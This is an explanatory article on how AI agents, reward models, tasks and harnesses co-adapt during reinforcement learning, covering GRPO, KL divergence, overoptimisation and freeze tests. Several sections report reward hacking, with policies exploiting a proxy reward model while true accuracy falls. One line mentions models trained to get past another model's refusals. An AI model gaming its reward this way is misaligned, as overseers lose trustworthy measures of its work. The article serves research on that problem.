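# Co-adaptation of AI agents with their reward models, environments and training processes

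## The parts of a training loop

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as repairing software or researching a question. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator and the tasks stay fixed while the agent changes. Many developers now let the evaluator or the tasks change too, so that changes in the agent lead to changes in them, and vice versa. This is co-adaptation, which many papers call co-evolution.

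A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report and a copy of the program's code, reads files, runs commands and submits a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the bug. A second model reads the record of that work and scores it between 0 and 1. Training repeats this over a large set of bug reports. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar system.

### Agent, environment and evaluator

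The agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model, which an engineer can change quickly without retraining anything. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, written formally as a probability π(*y* | *x*) for each possible output *y* given a task *x*. Training changes the policy by changing the weights, but a new prompt changes it too. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the prompt and the memory among the policy's parameters, alongside the model.

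The environment is whatever the agent acts in. For the coding agent, this includes the bug reports, code repositories and command line. For other agents, it may include simulated users. The survey's formal definition of the environment also includes the reward, which is the number assigned to an attempt. When several parts of a loop change, it is easier to treat scoring separately, because a team may freeze its tasks and retrain its scorer, or do the reverse.

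An evaluator is anything that scores behaviour, from a suite of software tests to a human reader. A reward model is an evaluator that has learned from examples and whose scores are used in training. The one in *SWE-RM* reads the full record of an attempt and predicts a single word, yes or no, for whether the agent fixed the bug. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Shum and colleagues trained it on earlier attempts by several models, which they had labelled by running tests. When they then trained an agent, they added this score to a reward of 1 if the tests passed, 0 if they failed and −0.5 if the agent never finished. The agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 human-checked bug reports, compared with 51.8 percent for an agent trained with the test-based reward alone.

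The last part is the update mechanism, the procedure that determines what changes in the system, when, and which changes stay. In the basic loop, it adjusts only the model's weights, after each batch of attempts.

### One round of training

A widely used update mechanism is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A round begins with a task, say one bug report. The current policy produces a group of separate attempts at it, and the evaluator scores each one. The procedure then works out how good each attempt was compared with the others in its group, a quantity known as the advantage:

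$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt *i* and *G* is the number of attempts. Suppose the coding agent writes four patches and the reward model gives them 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Patch | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
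| B | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.20 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update raises the probability of patches A and B and lowers that of C and D, pushing hardest on A and D. Every word fragment in a patch receives the advantage of the whole patch, so a pointless edit in patch A becomes more likely along with the useful ones. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.29 and an advantage of about 1.2 for patch A.

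Since the formula subtracts the mean, training is unaffected if the reward model raises every patch's score by the same amount. Because of the division, scores of 0.585, 0.555, 0.545 and 0.515 give exactly the same four advantages as the scores in the table. The loop therefore trains as strongly on a difference of a few hundredths between near-identical patches as on the difference between a working patch and a broken one.

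GRPO also limits each step by comparing each word fragment's new probability with its old one and no longer pushing once the ratio leaves a set range. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual limit as 20 percent, so if a fragment starts with probability 0.01, GRPO stops pushing it up in that step once it reaches 0.012. The updated policy then generates new attempts for the next round. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

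### How far the policy has moved

After many rounds the policy may behave quite differently from the model that entered training. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we sample outputs from the trained policy π, divide each output's probability under π by its probability under the reference policy (usually the starting policy), and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the starting policy chose between two patches with equal probability and the trained policy picks one of them nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

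Designers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the training objective to keep the policy near a reference model whose behaviour they know. *DeepSeekMath* applied this penalty, but a second version of its procedure resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that training a model to reason at length moves it far from the original model anyway.

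KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether the policy has improved. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment on legal questions in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between training steps 15 and 45, while the average training reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The sample is small, with a drop of 14 questions, but it is enough to show that a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that accuracy is holding up.

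### The intended goal and the proxy

The legal model improved on the measure used in its training loop but got worse on another measure that was not in the loop. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for what the designers want and $\tilde r$ for the proxy that training maximises, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. They say reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the goal.

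The coding agent's reward is two steps removed from what the people who run a software project want, which is a patch they would accept and be willing to maintain. Tests check part of that, and the reward model estimates whether the tests would pass. Even the gap between passing the tests and being accepted is large, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a submitted patch). METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of human patches that their projects had in fact adopted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no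 chance to revise after feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do.

Tests are also sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct patches over details missing from the task description, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Training on such tasks would discourage some good patches and encourage some bad ones.

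It is also hard to tell in advance whether a reward model is good enough. Shum and colleagues compared two that improved an agent's results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to pick the best of several patches. Training with one produced steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The model that failed separated good attempts from bad ones less cleanly across the whole range, and its scores were poor estimates of the actual chance of success. These flaws matter more in training because GRPO uses every score in the group, while picking the best patch only requires the top of the ranking to be right.

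### What happens when the reward model stays fixed

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. They call this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

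$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where α sets the early gain and β the damage. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak came later and stood higher, but it still came.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the labelled examples, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. This works until the policy starts to write answers longer than any in those examples. In their runs, adding a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at any given KL distance from the initial policy, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

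Later work has found the same shape well outside that setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on human preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found it under GRPO with an AI judge that marked medical answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge marked the same policy's answers on a separate test. The policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 percent. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, so the size of the gap means little, but a constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

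So far, remedies have delayed the decline more than they have prevented it. Yang and colleagues hid a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would work every time. With this change, their largest model's score on science questions fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists other remedies, including scoring with several reward models at once.

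Collecting more preference comparisons for the reward model increases the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that this gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* passes about log *M*, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested in the paper, raises √log *M* by only about 40 percent. The experiments selected among answers sampled in advance and did not train a policy, so the exact curve may differ in a real training loop. The theory also assumes that designers choose all the comparisons beforehand, so it does not cover loops where they collect new ones on the current policy's outputs.

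### Why designers change more than the policy

When a reward model becomes unreliable during training, the obvious response is to collect new comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice as training goes on. Its iterated procedure generates new training data from the current policy's outputs and continues training the reward model on them, mixed with 10 percent of older data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit of using a new reward model at each stage of training. They calculated that covering the same total distance *d* in *k* stages would raise the final true score by β*d* log *k*. They had not tested the estimate's assumptions, chiefly that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

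Fixed tasks stop being useful for a different reason, which follows from the advantage formula. If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. For an agent that solves a task with probability *p*, a group of four pass-or-fail attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 87.5 percent at *p* = 0.5 and under 19 percent at *p* = 0.95. *DAPO* reports that the share of fully solved tasks kept growing during training. It therefore keeps sampling until each batch contains only tasks with mixed results, a step that raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 percent. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes any task the model solves more than 80 percent of the time. Filtering saves computation, but it adds no new tasks, so the pool of useful ones shrinks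 as the agent improves.

The coding agent in the example has a subtler problem, because its reward model returns fractions and almost never gives exact ties. On a bug that the agent always fixes, one correct patch may get 0.93 and another 0.91. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small difference change the policy about as much as a large one would. Unless the difference reflects real quality, the policy then learns the reward model's errors.

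Even when tests are the evaluator, a model can improve on a fixed set of problems without improving in general. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a small coding model with GRPO on 311 problems. Between the fourth and fifth iterations of their tests-only run, the pass rate on those problems rose from 64.9 to 67.2 percent, while the pass rate on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 81.6 to 79.6 percent, its level before training. Because the drop is about three problems in a single run, it is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't show improvement either.

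Designers retrain the reward model on the agent's latest outputs, choose new tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability, and rewrite the harness to work around mistakes the agent keeps making. Each of these changes makes one part of the loop depend on another. For example, the reward model is trained on the policy's outputs, and its scores then influence which outputs the next policy produces.

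## How to decide whether a system co-adapts

An agent and its reward model co-adapt only if the reward model is retrained on the agent's latest outputs, the new reward model changes what the agent learns next, and the agent's new behaviour is used to train a later version of the reward model. This matters because an error in a reward model that learns from the agent can grow from one round to the next, whereas an error in a frozen one doesn't change during training.

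### A formal definition

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, describe a system as a pair *S* = (*A*, *E*). *A* is the collection of agents, together with their roles and lines of communication. *E* is everything outside the agents that they act on and receive feedback from. An agent counts as changed when either its model or its harness changes. The system co-evolves when

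$$S^{t+1} = \Omega(S^t, \tau^t)$$

$$\exists\, x \neq y \in S^t:\quad x^{t+1} \neq x^t,\quad y^{t+1} \neq y^t,\quad x \overset{\text{evolutionary pressure}}{\longleftrightarrow} y$$

In the first line, $S^t$ is the system at step *t*, and $\tau^t$ is its accumulated record of reasoning, actions and observations. The evolution mechanism, Ω, takes both and produces the next version of the system. Ω covers how the system is updated, the setting in which changes take place and how to judge them. The second line requires two different parts of the system, *x* and *y*, that both change from one step to the next. The double arrow means that each puts evolutionary pressure on the other, so a change in one alters how the other develops. For the coding agent, *x* could be the policy and *y* the reward model.

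Read literally, the formula requires both parts to change in the same step, which would rule out loops that update them in turn. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts those loops as co-evolution. It calls them asynchronous, to distinguish them from synchronous loops, which update the agent and environment within the same training cycle. The formula covers both kinds if a step is long enough to include an update to each part.

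Liu and colleagues' own definition refers to persistent *improvement* on both sides, whereas the formula requires only change. A policy and a reward model that lead each other steadily away from the intended goal would satisfy the formula. The formula is therefore more useful for judging a loop, because anyone doing so also needs to recognise loops that are failing.

Agents can talk, cooperate or compete indefinitely without changing. Zong and colleagues count such interaction as co-evolution only if it leaves lasting updates in several agents and those updates go on shaping one another. They also exclude continual learning, where one learner keeps updating by a procedure that may never change. Self-play, in which a learner practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, doesn't qualify if only the current learner changes. (Research on neural networks has an unrelated use of "co-adaptation",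 for individual units that become useful only in combination with particular other units.)

### Three stages

Zong and colleagues sort co-evolving systems into three stages, according to how much of the system can change:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Agents with agents:}\quad & A^{t+1} = \Omega(A^t, E, \tau^t) \\
\text{Agents with environment:}\quad & (A^{t+1}, E^{t+1}) = \Omega(A^t, E^t, \tau^t) \\
\text{Meta co-evolution:}\quad & \Omega^{t+1} = \Gamma^t(S^t, \Omega^t, \tau^t), \quad S^{t+1} = \Omega^{t+1}(S^t, \tau^t)
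\end{aligned}$$

In the first stage, *E* has no time index because the environment stays fixed while the agents adapt to one another. In some safety training, for example, one model writes prompts to get past another model's refusals, and the second learns to resist them. In the second stage, the environment also changes, through new tasks, new feedback or new worlds to act in. In the third, a process Γ revises the evolution mechanism itself before the mechanism produces the next version of the system.

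The third stage also requires that the revision result from the joint behaviour of parts that are already co-evolving, and that it then change the conditions under which they continue to co-evolve. A lone agent that rewrites its own improvement procedure doesn't meet this requirement, and Zong and colleagues acknowledge that little existing work does.

An evaluator can fall into either of the first two stages. Zong and colleagues generally treat feedback as part of the environment, so they put CURE, whose unit tests evolve along with a coding model, in the second stage. But they put RL Tango in the first stage because they regard its verifier, which is trained alongside a reasoning model, as a collaborator. A system's stage therefore shows where someone drew the boundary between agents and environment, not how strongly the parts affect each other.

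### From "evolutionary pressure" to a test

In the formula, evolutionary pressure is only a label above an arrow, and Zong and colleagues don't define a way to measure it. The closest they come is to collect published cases where researchers ran the same system twice, once with the agent's counterpart held static and once with it evolving, and average the differences in score. This average estimates how much the counterpart's evolution affects performance, but it doesn't show whether the counterpart's changes depended on the agent, which is the other direction of the double arrow.

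In *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, the biologists Masri, Branca and colleagues (2015) found that a nematode worm and a bacterium that kills it each evolved differently depending on whether the other was evolving too. They let the two species evolve together and, in parallel, let each evolve against the other's original population, which they took from a frozen stock at every transfer. Worms became better at surviving the original bacterium only if they had evolved alongside a changing one. The bacteria generally stayed lethal when the worms evolved too, but more than half of the bacterial populations died out when the worms did not evolve.

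The same idea gives a procedure for training loops. This procedure is an interpretation of the definition, and Zong and colleagues do not propose it.

1. List the components: the model, harness, evaluator, environment and update mechanism.
2. Mark the ones that change lastingly, meaning that the change carries over into later tasks and later updates.
3. Draw an arrow from *x* to *y* wherever the current state of *x* enters the update of *y*, and name the channel, such as training data, scores or logs.
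4. Freeze each component in turn. From one saved checkpoint, continue the run several times with everything updating and several times with *x* frozen, and see whether *y* takes a different path. Then freeze *y* and look at *x*.

Two components co-adapt if freezing either one changes how the other develops. If the reward model is frozen, for example, the coding agent continues to train, and any difference from the normal run comes from the reward model not changing. Removing the reward model would show only that its scores matter, because the agent could no longer train on them.

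Since training involves random sampling, two identical runs also end in different places. The effect of *x* on *y* is therefore the extra distance that freezing adds:

$$\Delta_{x \to y} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(y_{\text{normal}},\, y_{x\text{ frozen}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(y_{\text{normal}},\, y'_{\text{normal}})\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{normal}}$ and $y'_{\text{normal}}$ come from separate normal runs, and *D* is a distance suited to the component. For a policy, *D* can be the KL divergence. For a reward model, it can be the share of answer pairs in a fixed set that two versions rank differently. For tasks, it can be the difference in how often a fixed solver succeeds. The difference in benchmark scores is a poor substitute, because two quite different policies can have the same score.

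### Why training logs can't settle the question

Suppose an agent's skill and the difficulty of its tasks are measured on the same scale. Skill starts at 100 and difficulty at 120, and in each round the agent closes half the gap. An adaptive curriculum then resets the difficulty to 20 percent above the agent's current skill, while a preset curriculum raises it by 10 percent per round whatever the agent does. The two curricula produce identical logs. Freezing the difficulty would not distinguish them, but freezing the agent would, because only the preset curriculum would keep raising the difficulty.

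| After three rounds | Adaptive curriculum | Preset curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Everything updating | Skill 133, difficulty 160 | Skill 133, difficulty 160 |
| Tasks frozen at the start | Skill 117.5 | Skill 117.5 |
| Agent frozen at the start | Difficulty 120 | Difficulty 160 |

Freezing the tasks holds the agent back equally whether the curriculum is adaptive or preset. Freezing the agent stops an adaptive curriculum from changing, while a preset one keeps changing as scheduled. A team that froze only the tasks would find that changing them helps the agent, and might wrongly conclude that the agent and tasks co-adapt.

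In deployed prediction systems, today's predictions almost always correlate strongly with tomorrow's, but *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) argues that only some form of randomised experiment can show that one influences the other. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also considers what would happen under a change, but does so to define an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

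With two components and three repeats of each condition, the full test takes nine runs, although these can be short branches from a checkpoint. Testing for influence in only one direction often takes less compute. For example, to find out whether the policy's changes affect the reward model, a team can leave the main run alone and train a second reward model on outputs from an older policy. The branches need to last long enough for a change in one component to affect the other, and even then the result can depend on when the test is done. Masri and colleagues compared evolved pairs with pairings that included an ancestor, and found signs of mutual adaptation after 12 and 20 transfers but no significant difference after 28. A single negative result is therefore weak evidence that two components are independent.

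### Six familiar arrangements

Often the design of a system already implies how the test would come out.

| System | What changes lastingly | What freezing would show | Co-adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed pipeline: one model plans, another writes code, tests check it | Nothing | Nothing to freeze | No |
| Agents that only exchange messages | Nothing, once the conversation ends | Nothing to freeze | No |
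| A curriculum on a preset schedule | The policy and the tasks | Freezing the tasks changes the policy's path, but freezing the policy leaves the tasks' path the same | No, the influence is one-way |
| An agent that updates its own memory | The agent | Tasks and evaluator stay the same whether or not the agent changes | No |
| A policy training against a frozen reward model | The policy | The reward model stays the same whether or not the policy changes | No |
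| A reward model that the team keeps retraining on the current policy's outputs, and whose scores train that policy | The policy and the reward model | Freezing either one changes the other's path | Yes |

An agent that updates its own memory improves from experience, and Gao and colleagues would call it self-evolving if the memory has a lasting effect on its behaviour. It would begin to co-adapt if a task generator used that memory to choose new tasks. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), in which a coding agent builds simulated worlds for another agent to train in, shows how small a change can make a system co-adapt. In the open-loop form, the builder receives no information about how the other agent performs, while in the closed-loop form it updates after each batch in response to that performance.

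The answer in the last row depends on how many times the team retrains the reward model, because Zong and colleagues' definition requires the policy and reward model to keep reshaping each other. If the team retrains the reward model once, halfway through, and then freezes it, each has influenced the other, but the mutual influence stops there. A practical minimum is that the policy trained on the new reward model supplies data for at least one further retraining.

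### Combining parts and coupling them

A system can benefit from two improved parts that never adapted to each other. For example, a team might tune a harness, train a model separately, and put the two together. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps distinguish such gains from those of co-adaptation. It trained a coding model while a second model rewrote the harness, using records of the coding model's successes and failures. It then compared this loop with restricted versions, each trained for 30 steps and tested once on 110 unseen software tasks.

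| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model and a pool of harnesses both update | 28 |
| Harness chosen by search before training, then frozen | 25 |
| Harness rewritten without records of the model's attempts | 23 |
| Original harness frozen throughout | 22 |
| Model and a single harness updated in turn | 21 |

The second row is a combination, because the search fitted the harness to the untrained model and could not respond to anything the model learned later. The full system solved three more tasks, which is the apparent benefit of continued coupling, but that difference is too small to rely on. Even its six-task lead over the frozen original harness is only about one standard error, treating the results as independent, and Chen and colleagues report one result for each version.

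These comparisons also mainly test one direction of influence. Freezing the harness shows what its changes do for the final agent. Withholding the records only partly removes the model's influence on the harness, because the loop still tests each new harness with the current model and ranks it by the results. In a longer experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a harness search around a fixed model, and the full system solved 27.6 percent of tasks against 21.2 percent. But the two used different search methods, and a higher score for model and harness together doesn't show that the model's training changed which harnesses emerged. Comparing the harnesses when each is paired with the same model would come closer to testing that.

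The last row shows why performance can be a misleading test for co-adaptation. The model and harness both changed in response to each other, yet the agent did no better than with a frozen harness. Chen and colleagues suggest that replacing the only harness causes an abrupt change in the training data and rewards, and that keeping several in use makes the change more gradual.

*ZeroVLN* (2026) gives a clearer case of parts that depend on each other's changes. It trains a navigation system in which one policy, the "brain", issues movement requests and another carries them out. Training only the second policy gave limited gains. Training only the brain raised the success rate at first, but the rate then fell below its starting point, while training both together kept improving it. One explanation is that the brain began making requests that its frozen partner could not carry out. If so, whether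 further training of the brain helped or hurt depended on whether its partner could adapt.

### Contested cases

Researchers disagree about whether a model and its harness can co-adapt. Zong and colleagues say no because they treat the two as one agent. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls joint improvement of the two co-evolution because each change alters the value of the other component. The freeze test works under either view, as long as the claim specifies which components it is about. But altering a component's value is a weaker condition than altering how it later changes. For example, a better harness can make a model more useful without affecting how anyone trains it next.

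Xiao and colleagues' own results show why the weaker condition isn't enough. They gave language models 24 hours to improve an agent by training its model, rewriting its harness or both. Of the runs that improved the agent, 28 passed an audit for cheating. In 25 of those, the first version submitted for scoring brought the largest gain, and later rounds of feedback added comparatively little. A system can therefore have a new model and a new harness with little sign that either changed in response to the other.

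The dispute about *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is whether both sides have to learn for a system to co-adapt. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, while a separate coding agent, the meta-agent, reads the training logs and edits the simulated user, the reward rules and some training settings. Cai and colleagues call this "asymmetric co-adaptation" because the environment is not a learned model and changes only through these edits. Liu and colleagues include *EAU* among their asynchronous systems. The formula does not require a component to change by learning, so program edits qualify if they last and depend on the policy.

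Some of the meta-agent's edits may not depend on what the policy has learned. If a verifier wrongly rejects correct work, for example, the meta-agent could find and repair the fault whatever the policy had learned. But if it adds a reward for partial progress because the policy rarely completes a task, that edit does depend on the policy's current ability. Running the meta-agent with a frozen policy would separate the two kinds of edit, because the meta-agent could still make repairs but would have no learning to respond to. Cai and colleagues compare their system with ordinary training that has no meta-agent, which tests only whether the edits affect the policy.

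When one model is both policy and judge, a team can still freeze one role by assigning it a saved copy of the weights. Zong and colleagues count agents that share a model as distinct if their harnesses give them different roles. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) froze the designer role of a model that both solved tasks and designed its own training environment. With everything else unchanged, the learner did worse when the untrained original designed the environment than when the current version did. So training had changed the designer role in a way that affected the learner.

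The reverse test is harder to interpret when the policy and the judge share weights. If the judge changes only because of this sharing, freezing the policy freezes the judge too. The two roles still co-adapt by the freeze test, since each update to the policy alters later judgements, which shape later updates. The builder may never have intended the judge to change, so the judge's scores on a fixed set of answers are worth checking even when nobody is training it to judge.

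Finally, some systems adapt during a task and then reset. A writer agent and a critic agent may adjust to each other over ten drafts, then begin the next assignment as they began the last. Liu and colleagues count this as lasting improvement only if the revision also changes something reusable, such as the model's weights or its harness; saving the finished draft isn't enough. Gao and colleagues similarly require a persistent effect on the agent's policy. But if developers later train both agents on transcripts of those sessions, the pair may co-adapt from one training round to the next even though each conversation starts afresh. The distinction between temporary and lasting adaptation is less clear in long tasks. Two agents that keep notes on each other during a week-long project may co-adapt within that week and retain nothing afterwards, so a claim that a system co-adapts is incomplete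 without the period it covers.

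## Training a policy and its reward model together

Researchers retrained reward models on a learner's latest behaviour well before language models became agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this to train simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the true score. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips without a hand-written scoring formula, using 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

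### The preference loop

Their method runs three processes at once.

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new version supplies the reward in the first process.

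On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true score, but results on Atari games were more mixed. The system collects comparisons most often at the start, to give the first reward model enough data, and then keeps collecting them at a falling rate as the policy reaches new situations.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later comparisons mattered by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning instead. This cuts the policy's influence on the reward model, much as freezing the policy would. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly.

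### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison tells the system which of two outputs is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards the model gives to outputs *A* and *B*, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers *A*. If the reward model gives one patch 1.5 and another 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first patch and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a less probable choice changes the rewards more.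 If three reviewers in four prefer the first patch, the best fit is a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. This lowers the prediction in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Without the cap, one careless click on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

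The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the same choices equally well, so comparisons can't show whether both patches are good or both are bad. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect GRPO. But a retrained reward model may score everything higher or lower than the previous version did, so a rise in average reward across versions is not by itself evidence of improvement.

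### Cooper, step by step

Human comparisons are slow to collect, but in mathematics a program can often check a response by comparing its final answer with a known one. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that one such program, Math-Verify, was much more reliable when it marked a response correct than when it marked one incorrect. Of the 360 responses it marked correct, 345 were in fact correct. But it missed 204 of the 549 correct responses in the test, mainly because it could not extract answers written in unexpected formats.

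Cooper uses this rule to keep a learned reward model up to date. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters, reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,700 responses for which Math-Verify and a language-model judge agreed. Cooper then repeats these steps throughout reinforcement learning:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question.
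2. The reward model scores them, and GRPO computes the policy's update from the scores.
3. Cooper picks, at random, one response that the rule marks correct. This is the good example.
4. An assistant model rewrites the good example so that the reasoning ends in a wrong answer. If the rule still marks the result correct, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains to score the good example above the bad one.

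The loss in the last step is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the rule and the assistant taking the place of a person. If Cooper can't construct a valid pair for a question, it skips the reward model's update, so the reward model learns nothing from questions on which the rule accepts none of the policy's responses.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models this way and compared them with versions trained on the rule alone or on a frozen copy of the same reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

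| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. For the Qwen model, Hong and colleagues report averages of 38.9 in the frozen row and 54.9 in the first row, which don't match the individual scores in those rows. By either set of averages, training against the frozen reward model left the policy far worse than no training. Around step 120, the policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 while its accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5.

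Throughout Cooper's training, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7 percent. The frozen model's accuracy was almost the same, at 89.4 percent, so benchmark accuracy did not predict that only one of the two would fail. The two presumably differed in how they scored the unusual outputs that the policy had learned to write, which a fixed benchmark is unlikely to contain.

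Cooper's bad examples are altered versions of correct work, so they don't necessarily resemble the outputs that fool the reward model. They may help because the good and bad examples in each pair share the policy's current style and differ mainly in the answer, so a reward model that relied on style could not tell them apart.

Retraining the reward model worked much better than freezing it, but Cooper beat the rule alone by only half a point on each model tested. Where a good rule exists, that is a small gain for the work of maintaining a second model. Cooper also depends on the rule and the reference answers, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on tasks without clear criteria for correctness.

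### A critic that learns with the policy

A separate model can also give advice in words. In ECHO, the system that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *No More Stale Feedback*, the policy attempts a task and a fixed external evaluator scores the attempt. A critic then writes eight different critiques, and the policy tries again with each one. The policy earns the score of each new attempt, while the critic earns a reward for the improvement:

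$$g = \ln\left(\frac{1.1 - s_{\text{before}}}{1.1 - s_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95. Li and colleagues designed the reward this way so that the critic would still benefit from finding small faults in nearly correct work.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, ECHO averaged 77.9 across four environments, compared with 70.6 for GRPO. Freezing the critic lowered the score by 5.5 to 14.3 points, depending on the environment. In two of the four, the agent did worse with a frozen critic than with none. On simulated science experiments, for example, it scored 68.6 with a frozen critic, compared with 79.1 for GRPO. Li and colleagues also found that the agent's typical mistakes changed during training. They suggest that an outdated critic gives redundant or irrelevant advice and that the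 policy follows it too closely.

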